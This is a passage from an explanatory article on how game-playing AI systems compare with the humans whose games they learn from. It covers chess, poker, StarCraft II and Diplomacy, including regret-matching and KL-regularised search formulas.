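Playing the network's favourite move raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average. The chance changed little on most moves but rose by over five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders, which a vote would remove. The network also agreed with Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, and chose one of its top five moves 66.9% of the time, up from 56.3%. These figures are still modest, and the network remained the underdog against Stockfish's lowest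 test setting.

Voting can correct errors only when players disagree, which might explain why the network capped at 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 may share gaps in their understanding of the game.

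They tested part of this by measuring how varied people's moves were in the same position. Their measure is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. On average, over about 3,000 common positions for each rating cap, variety was highest among players rated below 1000, lower among those below 1300 and lowest among those below 1500, as the explanation requires.

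The support is fairly weak. Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of variety from the effects of everything else that changes with rating. After about move 16, most positions occur only once in the records, so the measurement covers mainly openings and some endgames and misses the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. Entropy also rises with any disagreement, including disagreement between two equally good openings.

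Zhang and colleagues controlled the variety directly in a small artificial task. Five simulated experts sorted random data into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they did not compare the models' skill with that of the people who wrote the training text.

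All three ChessFormers finished near 1500, but a similar network can apparently play well above that, which suggests that the limit was not due to using such a small network to play from a list of moves. The similar network is a model by Karvonen, whose training code Zhang and colleagues adapted. It learned from games in which a strong engine always played White. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives it an estimated rating of 2000 when it plays White, but only 1301 over both colours. It therefore plays far better on the side where it had better moves to copy. Its ratings and ChessFormer's are not on identical scales, so the comparison is approximate.

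### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained a transformer to play chess without search, but on Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates the model's rating at 2682, based on games against Stockfish at various settings. This is over a thousand points above the ChessFormers and well within the grandmaster range.

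So neither the transformer design nor the lack of search explains why the ChessFormers played like average club members. The labels, the answers a network learns to give, must account for much of the difference. Stockfish plays far better than a 1500-rated human, and its evaluations contain more information than a game record, which shows the move a player chose but not how good it was or how the alternatives compared.

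The comparison does not show exactly how much the labels contributed, because the networks differ in other ways and the ChessFormers were deliberately trained on games by weak players. A better test would be to train the same network twice on the same positions, once with masters' moves as the labels and once with an engine's evaluations.

Ruoss and colleagues' network learned by imitating a superhuman program. The network's strength therefore does not show that imitation has a limit, or that training on human games would have made it as strong. Its training was closer to that of AlphaGo Zero, whose network also improved by copying better moves that a search had found.

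### How well general language models play

Large language models learn about chess from text written for other purposes, and developers have also trained recent models with reinforcement learning. Many generate long chains of reasoning before choosing a move. Their results therefore measure current ability, not how well a model can play by copying human games.

General-purpose language models were still weak at chess in 2025. In *LLM CHESS*, a benchmark by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, outplayed the average Chess.com player, who was rated 611. o3 also came first at the first Kaggle Game Arena, a series of contests between language models that Google's Kaggle launched in August 2025. According to the news site Chessdom, the organisers estimated its human-equivalent rating at 1686.

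In the chess contest described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the position and all the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves, and loses after four invalid attempts in a row. Each pair of models plays 40 games. Among leading models from early 2026, the openings were roughly even, and the stronger models pulled ahead in the middle of the game. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries per game, mostly late in the game. One common error was leaving the king in check. *Game Arena* suggests that memorised openings help hide this weakness early on. However, starting from 20 different openings barely changed the rankings, so the leaders were not winning just by repeating a familiar line.

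Game Arena sets the weakest model's chess rating at zero, so its ratings can't be compared directly with human ratings. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated three models on the Lichess scale by having each play 32 games against eight engines. The table below also includes human titles for comparison and two systems described later.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2,987 |
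| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen, a specialised chess-language model | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

With so few games, each model's estimated rating could easily be off by a hundred points or more. Even so, the best of the three general models played far above the average Lichess member but well below a typical grandmaster.

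Newer models are stronger. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) reports Game Arena results for 39 models in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led at chess with 1,648 points, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1,459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1,437. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1,315. Adding Carbon's 333-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro to the latter's Lichess rating would put Carbon at about 2,530, close to the median international master. This estimate is rough and perhaps too high, because the three models in both studies are further apart in Game Arena than on the Lichess scale. Carbon also used about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) per turn, so it deliberated at length before moving.

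Queen, the specialised model in the table, is much smaller, with four billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to Leela Chess Zero's network, which evaluates the position. They first trained the combined model to answer questions about positions, such as which pieces attack a given square, and then to write chess explanations like those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In each later round, the model explained the positions after its most promising moves, and another language model combined these explanations into one. Stockfish helped filter out bad combined explanations, and the model then learned to give the remaining ones directly. Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds, although it fell once.

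Much of that skill came from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) gives the Leela network's rating as 2,987, higher than Queen's. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written list of the pieces, the model's rating fell from 1,782 to 514, the figure they assign for losing every game. They made this comparison just after the training on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, so it does not show how much a version without Leela could have improved in the later rounds.

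The first teacher also affected the results. In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with simple ones that a program filled in from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. That version started at 2,115 instead of 1,782, and after three rounds it was still ahead, 2,497 to 2,346.

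## Poker and StarCraft II: games with hidden information

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and StarCraft II players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The programs that first beat professionals at no-limit poker used almost no human examples and worked out their strategies by playing against themselves, so they don't show a system reaching expert level by copying people and then surpassing them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is closer to that pattern because it began by copying people and stayed close to human play throughout its later training.

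Most of the poker research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear during the hand. In each round of betting, a player can bet, call (match the other's bet) or fold (give up the hand). Researchers often measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands, and professionals consider a win rate of 5 sizeable, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

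### Why poker is hard to copy

Good poker players randomize their actions in exact proportions. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, a player bets another 100, and the opponent's hand can beat only a bluff. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling breaks even, since 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0. If 40% are bluffs, an opponent who always calls gains 20 chips per call on average. If only 20% are bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and the player's strong hands win nothing extra. A system that imitates experts but bluffs slightly too often can therefore lose money even though an expert might have made every one of its bets.

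Imitation can in principle learn the right proportions from enough examples, but the low-temperature sampling that let the ChessFormers outplay the players they imitated would ruin those proportions. Suppose a group of people plays rock-paper-scissors almost evenly, choosing rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins only four more games in a hundred than they lose. A program that copies the group but always picks its most common move plays rock every time, and loses every game to that opponent.

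Hidden cards also make human poker games harder to learn from. When a bet makes the opponent fold, nobody has to show their cards, so a successful bluff looks the same in the public record as a strong hand. Training only on hands where the players showed their cards would leave out the bluffs that worked. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a dataset in which players' private cards were often unknown and weak players' mistakes biased the examples.

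There is little evidence of how well a poker program could play by imitating strong human players, partly because researchers found a better method early. SARTRE, a program by Jonathan Rubin and Ian Watson, reused decisions from similar situations in past hands, but those hands came from a leading poker program rather than from people. *SpinGPT* trained a language model on 320,000 decisions by high-stakes players, then used reinforcement learning on 270,000 hands from a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play. The model beat Slumbot, an older competition winner, by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9. The result doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from the human decisions.

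### Learning from regret

The better method grew out of regret matching, which is easy to follow in rock-paper-scissors. After each round, the program works out how much more it would have scored with each alternative. Suppose it plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have drawn and scored 0, so the program's regret for not playing paper is 1. Scissors would have won and scored +1, so the regret for scissors is 2. The regret for rock is 0. The program adds up these regrets over all rounds and chooses its next move with probabilities

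p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

where R(a) is the total regret for move a and the sum runs over all the moves. Its next strategy is therefore paper 1/3 and scissors 2/3, with no rock. If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the new strategy is rock 1/6, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/3.

If two programs play each other this way, their current strategies may keep cycling, but each program's average strategy approaches playing each move one third of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the programs need no human examples to find it. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats.

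Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends regret matching to games with many decisions. It keeps a separate set of regrets for every situation I that a player can distinguish, meaning the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far:

R(I, a) = Σ [v(I, a) − v(I)]

The sum runs over all rounds of training. Here v(I, a) is the value of taking action a in situation I, and v(I) is the value of the program's current mixture of actions. Both are weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regrets are called counterfactual. Suppose folding is worth 0 and calling is worth 2 big blinds, and the program does each half the time, for an average of 1. Before weighting, its regret is +1 for calling and −1 for folding. If the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there one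 time in ten, CFR adds 0.1 to the total for calling and subtracts 0.1 from the total for folding.

### Searching without seeing the cards

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Early programs therefore solved a simplified game of about 10^14 situations, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Moravčík and colleagues report that a simple attack could beat several top competition programs of this kind by more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, over four times what the programs would have lost by always folding.

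Moravčík and colleagues' own program, DeepStack, instead worked out a fresh strategy for each decision during play. This is harder in poker than in Go, where a position has the same value however the players reached it. A large bet means one thing from a player who never bluffs and another from one who often does, so a poker program has to consider which hands each player would have played this way. At each of its turns, DeepStack went through these steps:

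1. Recall how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given its own earlier actions, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might hold.
2. Build a small tree of possible bets and replies, using a neural network to estimate the values of situations beyond its edge.
3. Run CFR on the tree, choose an action at random in the resulting proportions, and throw the rest of the strategy away.

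A single graphics card could do this in under five seconds. The main networks learned from 11 million randomly generated poker situations, with CFR supplying the answers, and no expert human games. Moravčík and colleagues proved that, without the limit on bet sizes, a method like this can come as close as desired to an equilibrium. The most that a perfect opponent could gain against it is less than

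k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of CFR, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Quadrupling the rounds halves the second term, but only better estimates reduce the first.

### Matches against professionals

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the other two programs famous for beating professionals. Libratus played two-player poker, and Pluribus played a six-player version.

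| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 48.6 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four heads-up specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 |

Luck can hide large differences in skill even over thousands of hands. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 22. Moravčík and colleagues then used AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of how much each player gained from lucky cards and from DeepStack's random choices. This barely changed the win rate but cut the margin of error to 4.

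The quality of the opponents is a bigger concern. DeepStack's opponents described themselves as professionals, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat those 11 by 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands, and its wins over ten of them were statistically significant. The best of them lost by only 7, which could have been luck. Only the top three won prizes, so the others had less reason to play carefully.

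Libratus faced stronger opposition, and Brown and Sandholm calculated a p-value of 0.0002 for its win. Human play had a small influence on the program. Each night, it computed better responses to bet sizes its opponents had used often, so people affected which situations it analyzed but not what it learned to do in them.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker (p = 0.028), because its win rate had a standard error of 2.5 even after AIVAT reduced the variance. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't guarantee against losses in games with more than two players. Pluribus nonetheless learned its basic strategy by self-play, without data from hands played by humans, and improved on it by searching during play.

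### Language models at the poker table

General language models play poker much worse than the specialised programs. They have read a great deal of human writing about the game, but *SpinGPT* notes that their training text contains far fewer high-quality game records for poker than for chess. PokerBench, a 2025 test by Richard Zhuang and colleagues, compares models' choices in 11,000 situations with a solver's. All the models tested fell short of optimal play, but training on the solver's answers improved them considerably.

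Copying explanations along with moves may not be enough to teach a model to reason correctly. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) created training data for other models by having a language model explain moves chosen by CFR. After behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning, a small model still made reasoning errors in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker.

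In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against their company's poker program, which had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16. A program that always folded or checked lost 64.6.

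A loss of 16 is close to what the specialists lost to Libratus, but it doesn't show that the model plays as well as they did, because the opponents were different programs and GTO Wizard's doesn't adapt to the player it faces. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium strategy. Similarly, a model loses nothing on this benchmark by choosing sensible actions in the wrong proportions. GPT-5.3 made this mistake. For example, before the shared cards appeared, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could have inferred what it held. In about 2% of hands, it also misread whether its own cards were of the same suit.

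Models have also played poker against each other, in a contest that Google announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models, chosen from the leading ones available in February 2026, play 900,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every series of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of these models at chess, lost 15.2. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. The contest included no human or specialised program, so its results rank the models but don't show how well any of them plays by human standards.

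### StarCraft II: what copying achieved

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy the opponent's buildings in real time. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions in a game of around ten minutes.

AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 (the top 22%), according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%.

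DeepMind tested this version in anonymous online games, 30 with each race. Its average rating was 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. That is a strong result for imitation, but the rating was only just above the minimum for players whose games it had copied. Extra training on the best players' games still left it about 2,500 points below them. Under the game's rating formula, a player that far behind would almost never win. Like AlphaGo's human-trained network, it played no better than the weaker players it had learned from.

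### Why self-play needed human games

Go programs can start self-play with random moves, because even random games end with a winner. In StarCraft, random actions almost never produce anything useful. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. It would have to carry out a long, precise series of actions to build aircraft, and then learn to use them well, before they could improve its play. Until then, every attempt would make it play worse, so reinforcement learning would steer it back to ground units.

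DeepMind dealt with this by using human games in three ways. Each program began as a copy of the imitation network. Later training penalised the program when the probabilities it gave to actions differed greatly from that network's. Training also sometimes rewarded the main programs for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the player's first 20 buildings and units.

Vinyals and colleagues tested each of these in a simpler setting, with one map and one race:

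| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games as well | 1,540 |

A bot that never acts is rated zero on this scale, and the easiest built-in bot is rated 418. Without human games, reinforcement learning produced a player weaker than the easiest bot. When the program started from imitation and was then free to depart from human play, it gained only 84 points. Most of the improvement came when training also kept the program close to human play, which gave it many workable strategies to refine.

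These experiments do not prove that learning such games without human data is impossible, because they were short and DeepMind had designed the system around human data. OpenAI Five, the team-playing successor to OpenAI's Dota 2 program, learned by self-play without human games and beat a professional team. But it played under simplified rules, and its developers wrote extra rewards by hand to guide its learning.

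### The league

Self-play in StarCraft can also go round in circles, much like rock-paper-scissors. A program learns a strategy that beats its current self, then another that beats that one, and may eventually return to the first after forgetting how to counter it. DeepMind's answer was a league of 12 programs, which trained for 44 days and added frozen copies of themselves along the way, almost 900 in total. It had three kinds of program:

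- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

The main agents spent half their games on past opponents, choosing each with a probability proportional to (1 − w)^k, where w is their chance of beating it and k is a positive constant. With k = 2, an opponent they beat half the time would appear 25 times as often as one they beat 90% of the time. This kept them training against strategies that still often beat them. In the simplified experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But the exploiters came from the same league and also started from human play, so the main agents could still have had undiscovered weaknesses, like those that attackers found in KataGo.

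After the full training, AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. This does not mean it could beat the best individual player, since 0.2% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players is some 180 people. The final test was also only 30 more games with each race, and opponents had little chance to learn AlphaStar's habits because they didn't know whom they were playing. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a leading professional, could still spot weaknesses in its play, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

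### The dispute over speed

An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, but critics attributed the win to inhuman speed. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarises an analysis that found five-second bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute and shorter bursts above 1,500. The analysis estimated that the fastest human could not sustain more than 500 actions a minute for longer than a second or two. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa finds the critics mostly right but warns that a fair comparison is harder than it looks.

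Imitation may have contributed to the problem. People often click several times when once would do, and some critics suspected that AlphaStar had copied this habit and used up its limited actions on useless clicks. If so, DeepMind would have had to raise the limit for it to play properly. Once AlphaStar stopped wasting clicks, the higher limit would have let it make more useful actions than any person could. This was speculation by outsiders, but it shows how imitation can pass on habits that make sense only for people.

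DeepMind worked with professional players to set stricter limits for the Grandmaster version. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera around the map as people do, and reacted about a tenth of a second late because of computing and network delays. Vinyals and colleagues report that its peak speeds were well below those of people. They also found that allowing more actions made it weaker, possibly because it then spent its training perfecting fast fighting instead of exploring strategies. It kept a few advantages over people, such as more accurate targeting outside the camera's view, but the stricter limits make its Grandmaster rating better evidence of strategic skill than the earlier 5–0 win.

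### Getting more from the same human games

Vinyals and colleagues needed new games to get from imitation to Grandmaster level. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) examined how much more a system could learn from recorded human games alone. Its systems trained on 1.4 million games from players in the top 22%, more than 30 years of play in total, and could not train on any new games.

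Their method, offline reinforcement learning, uses something that imitation ignores, which is who won. The simplest successful version began by copying the players. It also trained a second network to estimate, from any moment in a game, how likely the player was to win. It then went through the recorded actions again, changing the policy's weights θ by

Δθ ∝ ρ · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

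V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values before and after an action a, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The reward r is zero until the game ends, γ slightly discounts later results, and ρ corrects for differences between the new policy π and the human one. The update makes an action more likely if the estimated value rose after it, say from 0.1 to 0.3, and less likely if the value fell, say from 0.1 to −0.2, even though a human chose that action.

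| System | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Human games | 1,380 |
| Imitation, then more training on top players' wins | Human games | 1,485 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Human games | 1,548 |
| Imitation with a value estimate and search during play | Human games | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar's final version | Human games, then the league | 2,968 |

The best system trained without new games has an expected score of about 76% against plain imitation, and 63% against imitation with extra training on top players' wins. Mathieu and colleagues also report win rates of at least 90% against the original AlphaStar imitation network, when a single network plays all three races. Much of that advantage came from better engineering, since their plain imitation system was already 209 points stronger than the original. Recorded games can produce a stronger player than copying alone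 does, but the league's new games added far more. AlphaStar's final version is almost 1,400 points above the best of these systems, although it also used separate networks for each race and far more computation.

Mathieu and colleagues also varied the amount of human data while keeping the length of training the same. A network trained to imitate a tenth of the games beat a built-in bot almost as often as one trained on all of them, but this apparent plateau lies far below the best players. A network trained only on games by players rated above 6,000 won 65% of its games against the bot, compared with 84% for one trained on everything, because those players had supplied only about 2% of the data. Training on all the games first and finishing with the best players' games worked better than either, at 89%. More of the same games added little for this particular network, but changes to the network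 still improved its results. Doubling its width raised its win rate from 76% to 83%, and a version with a memory kept improving when it trained for longer.

The recorded games also limited how much search could help. Search during play made the system stronger, but when Mathieu and colleagues trained the policy to copy the search's choices, as AlphaGo Zero did, it ended up repeating a few actions whose value it overestimated. AlphaGo Zero would have corrected those estimates by playing the actions and losing, which a system that learns only from recorded games can't do.

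## Diplomacy: why self-play alone failed

AlphaStar's training kept it close to human play mainly so that it would have workable strategies to refine. Diplomacy gives a program another reason to stay close to human play. A player can rarely win without help from the other players, who are people with their own habits of cooperation.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power in the early twentieth century. The map has 75 regions, 34 with supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these centres wins. Each turn, everyone secretly writes an order for each of their armies and fleets, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its place, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Support strengthens an attack or a defence, so players form alliances. However, promises are not binding and only one player can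 win. In the full game, players negotiate in private between turns. In the "no-press" version they cannot send messages, but they can still signal with their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack.

Many games end in a draw, which researchers usually score by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. A player who averages more than that is doing better than the average opponent.

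### Copying recorded games

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a neural network trained on a collection of 156,468 human games to predict players' orders. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it could see the player's actual orders for earlier units, but got a player's complete set of orders right only 23.5% of the time. A lone DipNet playing six copies of Albert, the best hand-written program, won 28.9% of games outright, while a lone Albert playing six DipNets won 5.8%.

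Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play. This didn't make it stronger overall, and it seems to have damaged cooperation. In games between imitation networks, 10.2% of the supports that players gave to each other's units were decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. After self-play the figure was 5.3%, although the programs supported each other slightly more often. Among people it was 7.7% without messages and 23.6% with private messages, so talking helps a lot. The self-play method was simple, and a better one might have avoided the damage.

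### Looking one turn ahead

The next big improvement came from search. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe SearchBot, which Facebook's AI researchers built around an improved imitation network. They trained the network only on the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot does the following:

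1. It uses the network to list the most likely sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. It estimates how combinations of these would turn out, by letting the network play everyone's next two or three turns and then predicting the final scores.
3. It uses regret matching, the method behind the poker programs, to find a near-equilibrium for the current turn, and plays its own part.

SearchBot learned only from human games and searched only the current turn. Yet a lone SearchBot scored 52.7% against six copies of its own imitation network, while a lone copy of the network scored 0.9% against six SearchBots. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

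Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program, with 35 games per program. The experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the improved imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played the programs in that order for each power, so practice should have helped them most against SearchBot. The 22.5% score is the most useful here because it suggests that even a network trained on better-than-average players was clearly weaker than experts. The 5.7% score may exaggerate SearchBot's skill, since six copies of one program have the advantage of responding to each other in compatible ways.

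### Self-play from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues removed the human games from training in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Their program, DORA, learned in a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's. It searched for a near-equilibrium on each turn of a self-play game, then trained one network to predict the resulting orders and another to predict the resulting scores.

The hard part was finding good orders, since a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations in a turn. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, France is doing well unless Austria finds one of two combinations, and a random guess would hit one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore took combinations that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept the changes that did better against the expected replies.

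This worked very well in a popular two-player version, France against Austria. DORA won 87% of 26 games against top players of that version, or 78% after an adjustment for luck, even though its opponents could play as many practice games against it as they wanted. It did this without human games, although results in StarCraft had suggested that self-play needs them when there are too many possible actions to explore at random. But a program trained only to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so DORA, like KataGo, was superhuman but had serious weaknesses.

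In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended heavily on the other players. The table also includes a version that started with networks trained on human games and used only human-like orders during self-play training.

| Lone program | Its six opponents | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
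| Self-play version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play version started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other. SearchBot should have done well if DORA were simply a weak player. DORA also did badly among programs trained by the same method from a different random start. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run probably produced its own way of playing, which worked only with others who played the same way.

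### Why the two-player guarantee does not carry over

In a balanced two-player game with no room for cooperation, self-play can aim for an equilibrium strategy, which, as in poker, no opponent can beat on average. If some opponent could, the program's training partner could gain by switching to that opponent's strategy, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. A human who plays differently from the training partner can't take advantage of the difference. The program therefore doesn't need to know how people play. (Real training only comes near an equilibrium, which is why specialised attackers could beat DORA and KataGo.)

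This argument fails when players can cooperate. Suppose one player has an army in Paris, an ally has one in Marseille, and they want to take Burgundy, which both armies can reach. Either Paris moves and Marseille supports it, or Marseille moves and Paris supports it. Both plans succeed and give each player 1 point. If both armies move or both support, the players gain nothing. Each plan is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing their order alone.

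Suppose two copies of a program learn the second plan, while people follow the first 90% of the time. The program succeeds every time with its copy but only 10% of the time with a person. More self-play will not help, because the program already gets a perfect score in training. Language is a more extreme case. Programs that invented a way to communicate with each other would almost certainly not invent English (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

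Self-play can work in games with more than two players. Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and beat professionals. But poker players mostly compete and have little need to coordinate, whereas Diplomacy players have to guess what their allies expect.

Human games are therefore valuable in Diplomacy even if the people in them play badly, because they show which conventions other players follow, and a program can't work those out from the rules. Used this way, game records serve more as measurements of the other players than as examples of how to play.

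### Copies that fall below their teachers

A network that copies human conventions also copies play that is often too weak. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that in games that need complex planning, imitation networks are much weaker than the experts they copy. They rely on earlier results and online ratings rather than their own tests against people. In chess, those ratings suggest that the weakest Maia networks outplay the people they copied, as the chess results above would suggest, but from each Maia to the next, the network's rating rises by much less than that of the players it copied. The Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them, except in very fast games. In Go, imitation networks trained on games by masters and top experts had reached only a middling expert level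 on online servers.

One likely reason is that strong players look ahead, while an imitation network must produce the same move in a single pass. Jacob and colleagues found evidence for this by adding a small tree search to the networks. The search used the same rule as AlphaGo's, in which a high value of the constant c keeps the search close to the human policy and a low value makes it rely mostly on its own estimates of who is winning.

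Search with a well-chosen c made the networks better at predicting human moves. Search had made Maia's predictions worse in an earlier test, but that test used the settings of an ordinary chess engine. The gain was largest for strong players with time to think. For players rated 1900 to 1999, it grew from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest.

Search also made the networks much stronger, as the table shows. The chess and Go results are for c = 2 and 50 simulations per move. The chess network is the strongest Maia, and the Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games. The Diplomacy results come from a different method, described next.

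| Game | Human choices predicted by the copy | With search | Result of search against the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 53.2% | 54.3% | 88.0% of points |
| Go | 57.8% | 58.5% | 87.6% of points |
| Diplomacy | About equal to search | About equal to the copy | 21.1% against six copies |

Search still scored about 86% in chess and 85% in Go when both sides used low-temperature sampling, which removes many random blunders, so the improvement in strength was not due only to the copies making such blunders. But strength alone is not enough to predict people's moves. KataGo's networks, which learned by self-play and ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched only about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

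### A penalty for departing from human play

Tree search of this kind does not work when everyone moves at once, so Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL for Diplomacy. It gives a policy π its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from τ, the policy learned from human games:

U(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. For fixed values of Q, the policy with the highest U is

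π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) e^(Q(b)/λ)

Each action starts with its human probability, which the formula then raises or lowers according to its value.

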